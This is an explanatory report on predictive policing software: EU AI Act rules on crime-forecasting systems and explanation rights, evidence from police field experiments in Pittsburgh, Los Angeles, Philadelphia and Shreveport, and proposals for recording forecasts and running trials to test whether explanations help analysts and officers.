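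Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 US adults for *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* and found that support for police AI did not depend on whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it properly. People preferred a local sheriff's office to the FBI, and there was some evidence of lower support for predictive policing among Black Americans. These findings are useful for understanding legitimacy, but public approval is a poor test of whether police are using a forecast competently.

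### What European law requires in December 2026

The AI Act bans predicting whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or traits, no matter what explanation comes with the prediction. The ban covers marketing and introducing such systems as well as using them.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives an example of a banned system, which predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Adding a token extra input would not make such a system legal, because any other basis for the assessment has to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Such a system counts as high-risk instead, and the police must assign people with the training and authority to question its output.

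In principle, the ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as a system that scores city areas for burglary or knife crime from past crime rates and street maps. The exemption no longer applies if a system uses the area's score to profile a person. For instance, a system that rates a man as a likely burglar because he lives on a high-crime street is making a forecast about a person, and the ban applies if it relies solely on his profile.

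The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. About a year after the guidelines were published, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the AI Act's bans.

The rules on high-risk systems start much later than the ban. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. The main dates are now:

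| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or traits |
| 2 August 2026 | Right to an explanation of individual decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Act's Annex III list, including police tools that assess a person's risk of offending |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already used before the duties began |

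Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions.

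The article provides for an explanation but not a correction, so someone who learns that a decision was based on a wrong record needs another legal route to change it.

It is also unclear how far people can rely on the right to an explanation before the end of 2027. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But the EU postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A police force could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet and so owes nobody an explanation. It could add that the Act exempts older systems until 2030 unless their design changes significantly. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the right. A court may have to decide.

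### Who can ask about a street

That dispute hardly matters for a purely place-based forecast. According to guidance from the European Commission's AI Act service desk, systems that predict the risk of crime at a location fall outside the Annex III entry on the risk of becoming a victim. They would fall under the entry on offending only if they predicted that specific people would commit crimes there. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) also cover what counts as high-risk. On the service desk's reading, an ordinary hot spot map is not on the Annex III list, so Article 86 gives residents of a flagged street no right to an explanation of it.

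Even if the map were on the list, residents would have to identify a decision about themselves. Sending a patrol to a street is a decision about police time that affects hundreds of people, most of them only slightly. A woman who passes officers every evening would struggle to show a significant effect on her alone. A man they have searched six times has a better claim, but the police could answer that each search was based on his behaviour, not the map.

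His position would change if software had combined the street's score with information about him, such as his address or number plate. The system would then be assessing a person, and the high-risk rules could apply. The EU's right to an explanation is therefore weakest for forecasts about places, the most common kind of crime forecast.

Courts become involved when a forecast contributes to action against someone. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, but that officers may take it into account. A judge who hears that software flagged the area should ask how likely a crime was there. In Southwest Los Angeles, a flagged area had about a 1% chance of a forecast crime during a twelve-hour shift, which is almost no evidence about a particular pedestrian. The judge would need that figure, the forecast for the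 day and the officer's other reasons for the stop, and SHAP values would add little to these.

According to the European Commission, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a person must use objective criteria to review individually each match produced by automated screening of airline passenger data. This review is meant to catch false matches and prevent discrimination. A place-based crime forecast produces no match to review, so the equivalent safeguard has to apply when an officer decides to stop someone.

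Auditors have somewhat better access. The European Union gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, the power to obtain documents that exist under the AI Act. They request these through the national authority that supervises AI systems. But the Act requires much less documentation for systems outside the high-risk list, so an equality body might find little to request about a hot spot model.

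Public disclosure duties suit street forecasts better, because nobody has to prove that a forecast was about them. The Dutch register entry for CAS is an example. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish what each tool is for, what data and method it uses, and how staff use it. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but not for local police forces. People can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, though police can refuse if disclosure would harm crime prevention and the public interest favours secrecy.

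Some American cities have their own rules for police surveillance technology. New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the city's police to publish a policy for each technology, covering what it can do and how officers may use it. Seattle requires an impact report and the city council's approval before a department acquires one. Both laws apply only to surveillance technology, which may not include forecasts made from ordinary crime records. Neither requires police to publish a model's weights or its forecasts. People who want those have to rely on public records law, and the Brennan Center had to sue under that law in New York.

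### A prototype that asks residents for information

Another approach lets residents help make the map. *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (Verush and Motwani, 2026) describes a prototype for Bern, Switzerland, that began as a student seminar project. It combines past crime, crowd density, recent reports (including those from residents), public events and the time of day to give each zone a score from 0 to 100 and one of six risk levels. Residents can receive alerts on their phones.

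An ordinary rule would treat a zone as either crowded or not. Fuzzy logic lets a zone be crowded to some degree between 0 and 1. One of the prototype's rules makes the risk very high if past crime and crowd density are both high. Another makes it "moderate or high" if event traffic is exceptional and past crime is moderate. In a common version of the method, a rule counts only as much as its least satisfied condition. With invented values for one zone on a festival evening, this gives:

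| Rule | How far each condition holds | Strength | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High past crime and dense crowds | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Very high (81–100, midpoint 90.5) |
| Exceptional event and moderate past crime | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Moderate (46–60, midpoint 53) |

A simple way to combine the rules is to average the midpoints, weighted by strength:

score = (0.5 × 90.5 + 0.4 × 53) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 73.8

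This falls in the "high" band, from 61 to 80. But the second rule allows "moderate or high". If the developers chose "high", with a midpoint of 70.5, the score would be 81.6 and the zone would become "very high". An administrator would then have to review the case before the public received any alert. Residents who could read the rules might notice this ambiguity and dispute it, which they couldn't do with a neural network. To check a score, they would also need the numbers behind words like "dense", which Verush and Motwani leave for local experts to calibrate.

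Reports from residents could fill gaps in police records, but they have their own biases. People with more time or more confidence in the authorities may report more, and an alert could make people on a street more watchful and lead them to report more. One rule delays public alerts based on unverified reports, but as written it would not lower the score that administrators see during the delay.

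Verush and Motwani showed the concept to 25 people. Twenty-two thought it useful, 23 accepted community reporting, and 18 were positive about trust and privacy when the presentation stressed safeguards such as anonymisation and human oversight. In hypothetical cases, about 20 interpreted the risk levels as intended. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the share of the population positive about trust and privacy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 86%.

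The study can show that people can understand the idea and which worries a developer should address. Participants feared excessive alerts, false reports and stigma for neighbourhoods, and some wanted a clear separation between confirmed incidents and predicted risk. Verush and Motwani say that their results are not evidence of predictive accuracy, fairness or a reduction in crime. Favourable ratings also do not show that the explanations are good, for the same reason as in the Dutch experiments. The framework includes feedback channels and audits but no procedure for residents to get a zone's risk level changed.

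### Publishing the map

The case for publishing everything is that outsiders can find errors that a model's makers miss, as they did with the Newark scorecard. If a force published its code, weights, input data and daily lists, residents could check the records for their own street, and researchers could test whether the forecasts beat a simple count. Residents also face extra stops, so they have a claim to know where police expect to make them.

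Police can answer that offenders could use a map of tonight's flagged cells to see which streets to avoid, and that anyone who wants to attack an officer could use it to choose where to wait. Publishing only the method may not prevent this, if New York's police were right that outsiders could use it to rebuild the forecasts. The map could also compromise privacy. Verush and Motwani point out that locations and incident details can identify people indirectly, and a cell with a single recorded assault may point to one household. A street marked in red on an official map may also keep a bad reputation after the crime there has stopped.

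Delaying publication is a compromise that works badly for stable hot spots. In Southwest Los Angeles, where the model's list changed slowly, a month-old list of twenty boxes would still include about twelve current ones. This stability also weakens the argument for secrecy, because offenders who know the area could probably name many of those places already. Police could also protect their plans by patrolling a random selection of the flagged boxes. If they visited 20 of 50 each night, someone with the full list would not know which 20.

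The arguments for secrecy are therefore most convincing for tonight's patrol plan and details that could identify victims, and much weaker for the list of inputs, the accuracy figures and the number of weeks each neighbourhood has spent on the hot spot list. An independent auditor could see the rest in confidence, including each day's forecast, the data behind it and the records of where patrols went. A court could obtain the forecast for the day of a disputed stop. This requires police to save their forecasts, which New York's department mostly failed to do.

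## Testing explanations against what police actually do

A police force that saves its forecasts and patrol records can use them to test its explanations as well as to answer complaints. Surveys show whether people like an explanation, but to find out whether it works, the force has to turn each claim about the explanation into a prediction about what analysts and officers will do.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
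|---|---|---|
| The forecast explains the patrol | Officers go to flagged cells more than they otherwise would | They stay away, or would have gone anyway |
| The explanation guides action | The tactic fits the factor that the explanation names | Officers use the same tactics whatever the factor |
| Users understand the model | They can predict its output for new cells | They do no better than colleagues who saw no explanation |
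| The explanation exposes errors | Users override more wrong forecasts but no more right ones | Overrides change equally for both |

An explanation can pass the removal tests for faithfulness and still fail all of these, because removal tests examine only the model.

### Did patrols go where the forecast said?

Pittsburgh has the clearest evidence that forecasts can change where officers go. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) split each of the city's six police zones in half. For a year from November 2017, the police received forecasts for one half of each zone, switching halves every week. The researchers also calculated hot spots for the other half but did not show them to the police. The forecasts covered 36 cells at a time, each 500 feet on a side, which together made up about 0.5% of the city.

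Officers made an average of 12.9 proactive patrols a week in each cell on their list and 1.9 in each hidden hot spot. The half that started with forecasts was chosen at random, so the forecasts probably account for most of the difference. Patrols averaged 35.5 minutes a day per cell, against a target of 45.

The listed cells had 71 serious violent crimes over the year, 25% fewer than the 95 in the hidden cells. The raw difference is borderline significant (p is about .06 if the crimes were independent). Fitzpatrick and colleagues have stronger statistical evidence from a model that relates crime to the number of patrols, but that number was not randomly assigned. They checked whether officers had favoured cells with more or less crime and found almost no correlation. Only foot patrols were associated with less crime. Across more than 24,000 patrols, officers made only four arrests during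 a patrol or in the half hour after it.

For half of the cells on the list, the police found chronic hot spots by counting each cell's serious violent crimes over the previous 12 months, a model that anyone could explain. The researchers had compared ten models, including three neural networks and two self-exciting processes. The count was the most accurate for lists covering up to 3% of the city, although most of the others were close behind. For the other half of the list, the police used a neural network to find temporary hot spots by predicting how far crime would rise above a cell's own 12-month average. Over the year, patrols of the temporary hot spots covered 9% of the city, compared with 1.8% for the chronic ones.

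Officers spent the same average time in both kinds of cell, so the lack of a simple explanation evidently didn't keep them away from the cells the neural network chose. But the police assigned officers to these cells, and the experiment did not vary what officers learned about why the cells were chosen. An honest explanation of a temporary hot spot might also have discouraged them, because serious violent crime was rare even there. The hidden temporary hot spots had 15 such crimes in 936 cell-weeks (one cell for one week), so at least 98% of those cell-weeks had none. The paper includes counts of patrols and minutes but not officers' reasons for skipping a cell.

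### When patrol records mislead

Los Angeles had automatic location data from police cars, but the totals greatly overstated the amount of patrolling. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covers PredPol and Operation LASER, a programme in which police staff chose the zones themselves. Its most detailed figures are for 40 LASER zones in 2018:

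| Police time in LASER zones | Hours |
|---|---|
| Total in the tracking system | 138,498 |
| Without cars that were not in service | about 67,500 |
| Part of this spent at the scene of calls and dispatches | about 26,300 |
| Part of this spent on stops, extra patrol and other work that officers mostly started themselves | about 9,500 |

Three of the police areas had drawn a zone around one of their own buildings, so the system counted parked police cars as patrols. These cars may account for up to a third of the patrol total. It is hard to see how cars in a police car park would deter crime, though the police argued that even an empty patrol car can. Activity that officers mostly started themselves came to about half an hour per zone per day.

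Records of the time police spent in PredPol's boxes had similar problems. Much of that time came from cars that were not in service or from officers driving through. The police also measured it in three ways, one of which relied on officers to report when they entered and left a box. An officer who forgot to sign out would appear to be patrolling it for hours. The inspector general found some long or repeated visits but generally could not tell whether the forecasts had prompted them, because the data did not include officers' reasons for going.

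The crime figures were inconclusive. Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones between 2017 and 2018 and by 4% elsewhere in the same police areas. The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had helped to reduce crime, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported when the police announced changes to the programme.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. Azavea's HunchLab software chose three 500-foot cells per district for one eight-hour shift a day. The forecasts covered property crime for three months and violent crime for another three. One group worked as usual without forecasts. In a second group, officers only heard about the cells at roll call. The other two groups also had a car dedicated to the cells, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. Philadelphia's police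 cars had no tracking devices to record whether they went to the cells.

Observers rode in the dedicated cars on 101 of roughly 1,820 shifts and noted the main activity every 15 minutes. In the property-crime phase, at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas for only 3.5 of the eight hours. The figure may have been lower on shifts without an observer, since officers with a researcher in the back seat had a reason to follow the plan. The ride-alongs did not cover the roll-call districts, although that condition most resembled how Los Angeles used PredPol.

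It is also unclear what should count as patrolling a cell one block wide. Many streets were one-way, so drivers had to pass through surrounding cells to return to the one they were patrolling. The researchers therefore added those cells to their analysis.

Property crime was 31% lower in the marked-car districts than in the control districts, but the margin of error runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. The control districts had only 68 property crimes in their target areas during the three-month phase, so even a true 31% reduction would mean about 21 fewer crimes across five districts. CrimeSolutions rates the experiment "No Effects".

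Nobody can now reconstruct why HunchLab chose a particular cell in Philadelphia, because the log files showing which inputs mattered were no longer available after Azavea sold the software in 2018. The software also slightly shuffled the highest-scoring cells at random, because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same places. A full explanation of why a cell was chosen would therefore sometimes have had to include chance. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher's *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* used the ride-alongs to study how the forecasts fitted officers' own ways of working, but the ICPSR archive does not include the field notes.

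### Did the tactic fit the reason?

Officers may go to a flagged cell but do something unrelated to the reason for the forecast. This happened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in an experiment that Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated for RAND, a research institute, in 2014. The police matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose three to receive forecasts from June to December 2012. The forecast maps showed 400-foot cells at high risk of property crime over the next month. The other three districts used ordinary maps of recent crime, and both groups could pay for extra patrols.

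The forecasts came from a logistic regression with seven inputs. Three were counts of earlier property crime, and the other four were vandalism, juvenile arrests, calls about disorderly conduct, and the presence of residents on probation or parole. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place.

In two of the forecast districts, officers stopped people for minor violations, questioned neighbours after burglaries and asked for tips about property crime. In the third, they concentrated on drugs and truancy because the commander believed the drug trade was behind the district's crime. He may have been right, but drug offences were not among the model's inputs, so a faithful explanation of a red cell could not have included them.

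The amount of patrolling also changed, from 1,144 officer hours in August to 410 in September. RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups of districts. In the two districts that focused on property crime, crime fell by 35% relative to the control districts in the first four months, but these two districts also put in far more hours, so their tactics may not have been the reason.

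Anyone who took the labels on Shreveport's maps literally would have overestimated the risk of crime in the high-risk cells. In a check on earlier data, cells with a stated risk of at least 60% had a crime in only 25% of months. The figure rose to 68% when the analysts also counted crimes within 400 feet of the cell, which makes the area roughly nine times as large.

From the third month, at officers' request, the maps also showed recent crimes, suspicious activity and previous patrols. Officers said the additions were useful, but RAND had no data on how they used them. Comparing patrol hours before and after the change would be misleading, because the hours fell sharply a month later and officers attributed the drop to illness, holidays, more attractive overtime and a shortage of air-conditioned cars.

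To test whether explanations guide action, a police force could record the main reason given for each map cell and the tactic officers chose there. It would need to allow for chance matches between the two. Suppose that 60 of 100 explanations name a recent burst of burglaries, which calls for patrols, and 40 name a lasting problem, which calls for advice about locks. Officers who ignored the explanations and patrolled every cell would still choose the fitting tactic 60% of the time. A higher rate of patrols in the cells with a recent burst than in the others would be evidence that the explanations guide officers' choices. It wouldn't show that the tactics reduce crime.

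### Can users predict the model?

People who say they understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. Two of the German analysts who tried the explanation tool for burglary forecasts said they understood the model better. But Beer and colleagues chose not to use quantitative measures with so few participants, and they did not test whether the analysts could predict a forecast.

In a short test of this kind, an analyst could look at the inputs for 20 unfamiliar cells, without the scores, and say whether the model flagged each one. If it had flagged half of them, guessing would produce about ten correct answers, and 15 or more only about once in 50 attempts. The equal split matters because most cells in a city are unflagged, so an analyst could otherwise do very well by always answering "no".

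An analyst who knows the city could do well on the test without understanding the model, by choosing streets with a bad reputation. The test should include cells where reputation and score differ, such as a notorious corner that has been quiet for a year. It should also have analysts predict how a score would change if, for example, the two latest burglaries were removed from the data. The results would be most informative when compared with those of analysts who had never seen an explanation.

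An analyst could pass this test easily with Pittsburgh's 12-month count, because anyone with the crime records could rank the cells, but would find it much harder with the city's neural network. Passing would show only that the analyst knows how the model behaves, since it is possible to predict a model's forecasts perfectly even when the model is bad.

### Do explanations expose wrong forecasts?

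Suppose that police flag 1,000 cell-weeks and that crime occurs in 300 of them. Analysts can keep or override each forecast. This is how three situations would turn out:

| | Right forecasts overridden | Wrong forecasts overridden | Forecasts kept | Kept forecasts with crime | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Explanations that expose errors | 45 of 300 (15%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 745 | 255 | 34% |
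| Explanations that only reassure | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 900 | 270 | 30% |

Reassuring explanations make analysts follow more forecasts, and a survey would probably show that trust had risen. The patrol list would also include 270 of the cells with crime instead of 240. That increase could look like a success, even though police would have to cover 100 more cells and each forecast the analysts kept would be no more likely to be right.

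Even very good explanations might improve precision only slightly, because most "wrong" forecasts contain no mistake that anyone could find. A cell with a true 30% risk has no crime 70% of the time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forecasts rely on faulty records, and only 12 of those cells have a crime. The other 800 forecasts are sound, and 288 of those cells have a crime. If explanations led analysts to override all the faulty forecasts and no others, precision would rise from 30% to 36%.

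Improvements this small are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point rise in the table at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 1,900 kept forecasts with explanations and 1,900 without. Because analysts override some forecasts, each group would need to start with about 2,400 to 2,600. At 50 flagged cells a week per group, the trial would take about a year.

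It would take longer still because forecasts come in clusters. One analyst judges many cells, and the same cells stay on the list for weeks, so 100 forecasts contain less information than 100 independent ones. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by

1 + (forecasts per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

With 20 kept forecasts per analyst and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each group would need about 3,700 kept forecasts.

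A trial can use its data better by comparing override rates directly. With explanations, the rate is 15 points higher for wrong forecasts than for right ones, and without explanations there is no gap. Detecting that difference would take only about 520 flagged cell-weeks per group before allowing for clustering, because the comparison also uses the forecasts that analysts rejected. It also tests more directly the original claim that explanations help people tell right forecasts from wrong ones.

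### How patrols distort the results

These calculations assume that patrols don't affect whether a forecast appears to be right. In practice, patrols may prevent the predicted crime or find crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Suppose that analysts override 200 of the 1,000 forecasts completely at random and that police patrol only the 800 cells they keep:

| Effect of patrols | Crime in kept cells | Crime in overridden cells | What the analysts appear to be doing |
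|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | Choosing at random |
| They prevent crime in a quarter of the cells that would have had it | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | Rejecting the better forecasts |
| They find a crime in a tenth of the quiet cells | 296 of 800 (37%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | Rejecting the worse forecasts |

The analysts have no skill in any of these cases. A police force whose patrols work well could conclude that its analysts' judgment is harmful, and one whose officers make many drug arrests could conclude that its analysts' judgment is excellent. The extra recorded crimes can also enter the model's data and start a feedback loop.

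If reassuring explanations led to more patrols and the patrols prevented crime, precision would fall even though the forecasts had not become worse.

If an officer visits a forecast location and no crime follows, the forecast could have been wrong or the visit could have prevented a crime. Researchers have dealt with this problem by measuring accuracy where police did not patrol in response to forecasts. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues reported the software's accuracy only for the control districts. For Plainfield, New Jersey, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excludes every forecast location that an officer visited. The Plainfield software came from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, which maintained that patrolling forecast locations makes crime there less likely.

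Only Plainfield supplied patrol data for a long enough period. Another place supplied two days' worth, and the rest replied that they had no such data or that it was not public. The remaining Plainfield sample had 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

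A rate this low can still be better than chance, since the model's boxes in Southwest Los Angeles beat chance with a rate of about 1%. To tell whether the software did better than chance, one would need to know how often the same types of crime occurred in boxes it did not flag. The Markup has published its code and data, so others can extend the analysis.

Leaving out patrolled boxes can also bias the results. If officers visited the boxes they thought most dangerous, the remaining boxes would make the software look worse than it was. If they visited the boxes closest to the police station, the bias could go either way. The Markup had no control over which boxes officers visited, but a police force can choose them at random.

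To test both the forecasts and the overrides fairly, analysts would first record whether they would keep or override each forecast. A computer would then randomly withhold extra patrols from some cells, whatever the analysts had decided, though police would still answer emergency calls there. Neither extra patrols nor officers' preferences would then affect the outcome in these cells. To reduce the remaining risk that police activity creates the crimes, the test should count only offences that victims or witnesses reported.

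This would leave some places without extra patrols despite their high forecast risk. But no police force can patrol everywhere, and Pittsburgh left half of its calculated hot spots without extra patrols each week. A bigger difficulty is that serious crime is rare. In Pittsburgh's hidden hot spots, no more than about 5% of cell-weeks had a serious violent crime. At that rate, detecting the gap in override rates would take about 2,100 withheld cell-weeks per group. Pittsburgh had 1,872 hidden cell-weeks in a year, or 936 for each of two groups. A force could get an answer sooner by testing forecasts of a more common offence, such as theft from vehicles.

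### What to record

Most of the evidence missing from past deployments would have been cheap to save at the time. For each forecast, a police force would need these records under one shared identifier:

| Record | What it should contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Time, cell, score, rank, model version, input values and any random adjustment | Philadelphia lost the files showing which inputs mattered |
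| Explanation | The exact text or chart, and whether the user opened it | An explanation that nobody opened cannot have affected a decision |
| Decision | The analyst's choice before and after seeing the explanation, with a reason for any override | A low override rate could mean agreement or inattention |
| Order | The tactic, the commander who chose it and the time allotted | Shreveport's districts used different tactics |
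| Patrol | Times of entry and exit, on foot or by car, in service or parked, and the reason for the visit | Los Angeles counted parked cars and could not tell why officers had come |
| Activity | Stops, searches, arrests, advice and contact with residents | A patrol can reduce crime and still harm residents |
| Outcome | Each crime's time, place and type, whether police discovered it, and later corrections | Police activity can change the crime figures |

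The force should keep the same patrol and crime records for cells just below the cut-off. Without them, it can't tell whether officers went to a cell because of the forecast or would have gone there anyway. That comparison made the Pittsburgh result convincing.

The log must preserve the data as they were when the model ran. If staff later correct a burglary's address, they should add the correction as a new entry. Otherwise, an auditor who reran the model would get a different score and might wrongly conclude that the original explanation was unfaithful.

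Officers should choose the reason for an override from a short list, such as "wrong location", "suspect arrested", "place has changed", "no officers available" or "other". Only the first three suggest a problem with the forecast. Counting staff shortages as rejections would make a busy week look like a sudden rise in scepticism about the forecasts. Officers may choose whichever answer is quickest, so someone should check a sample against the records.

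### What to randomise

None of these five deployments compared officers who received explanations with officers who did not. In 2025, Beer and colleagues wrote that there was still little evidence on whether explanation tools were useful in everyday police work. The vignette experiments randomised explanations but used invented decisions, and the Dutch ethnography followed real decisions without a comparison group. A live trial would have to randomise explanations and follow the real decisions officers make.

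A force testing explanations should assign whole teams or districts to one condition and keep them in it. If only some cells came with explanations, an analyst who learned from one that recent burglaries raise a score would apply that knowledge to the other cells. Swapping conditions every week would cause the same problem, because people remember what they have learned. Weekly swaps worked in Pittsburgh because a patrol's deterrent effect usually fades within an hour or two.

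A trial would ideally have three groups:

1. Analysts in the first group would see only the map.
2. The second group would see the map and a plain list of recent incidents in each cell.
3. The third group would also see an explanation of the model's score.

The incident list matters because analysts might benefit from new facts without knowing how the model used them. The German analysts and Shreveport's officers valued such facts. If the second and third groups made equally good decisions, the force could leave the model unexplained.

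All three groups would need the same forecasts, patrol hours and choice of tactics. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, a summary of the RAND study, recommends giving both groups equal effort, checking that officers carry out the plan, and comparing where patrols go under forecasts and under ordinary hot spot maps. It also warns that offenders may respond to patrols in ways that make the forecasts less accurate. Everyone would have to record a decision before seeing extra information, because the groups would otherwise differ in how carefully they had thought about each cell. Six districts, as in Shreveport, would be too few, so several police forces might need to take part.

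Finding participants could be hard. Mehrotra and colleagues used retired officers partly because serving Dutch officers hesitated to join a study during the debate about the EU's AI Act. Officers may also worry that managers will use a record of their overrides to judge them. If so, they will override less often, and the trial will measure their caution instead of their judgment. The researchers could store names separately from the override records and give managers only group results.

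A force too small for a live trial could start with an exercise on old forecasts. Its staff could take 40 of them, move some burglaries to the wrong address in copies of the data behind ten, and rerun the model on the altered data. All the analysts would try to find the faulty forecasts, but only half would get explanations. Because the staff had planted the errors, they could check the analysts' answers without waiting for a crime or sending out a patrol. The exercise would show whether explanations help analysts find mistakes of this kind, though analysts with a real shift to plan may have less time to look for them.
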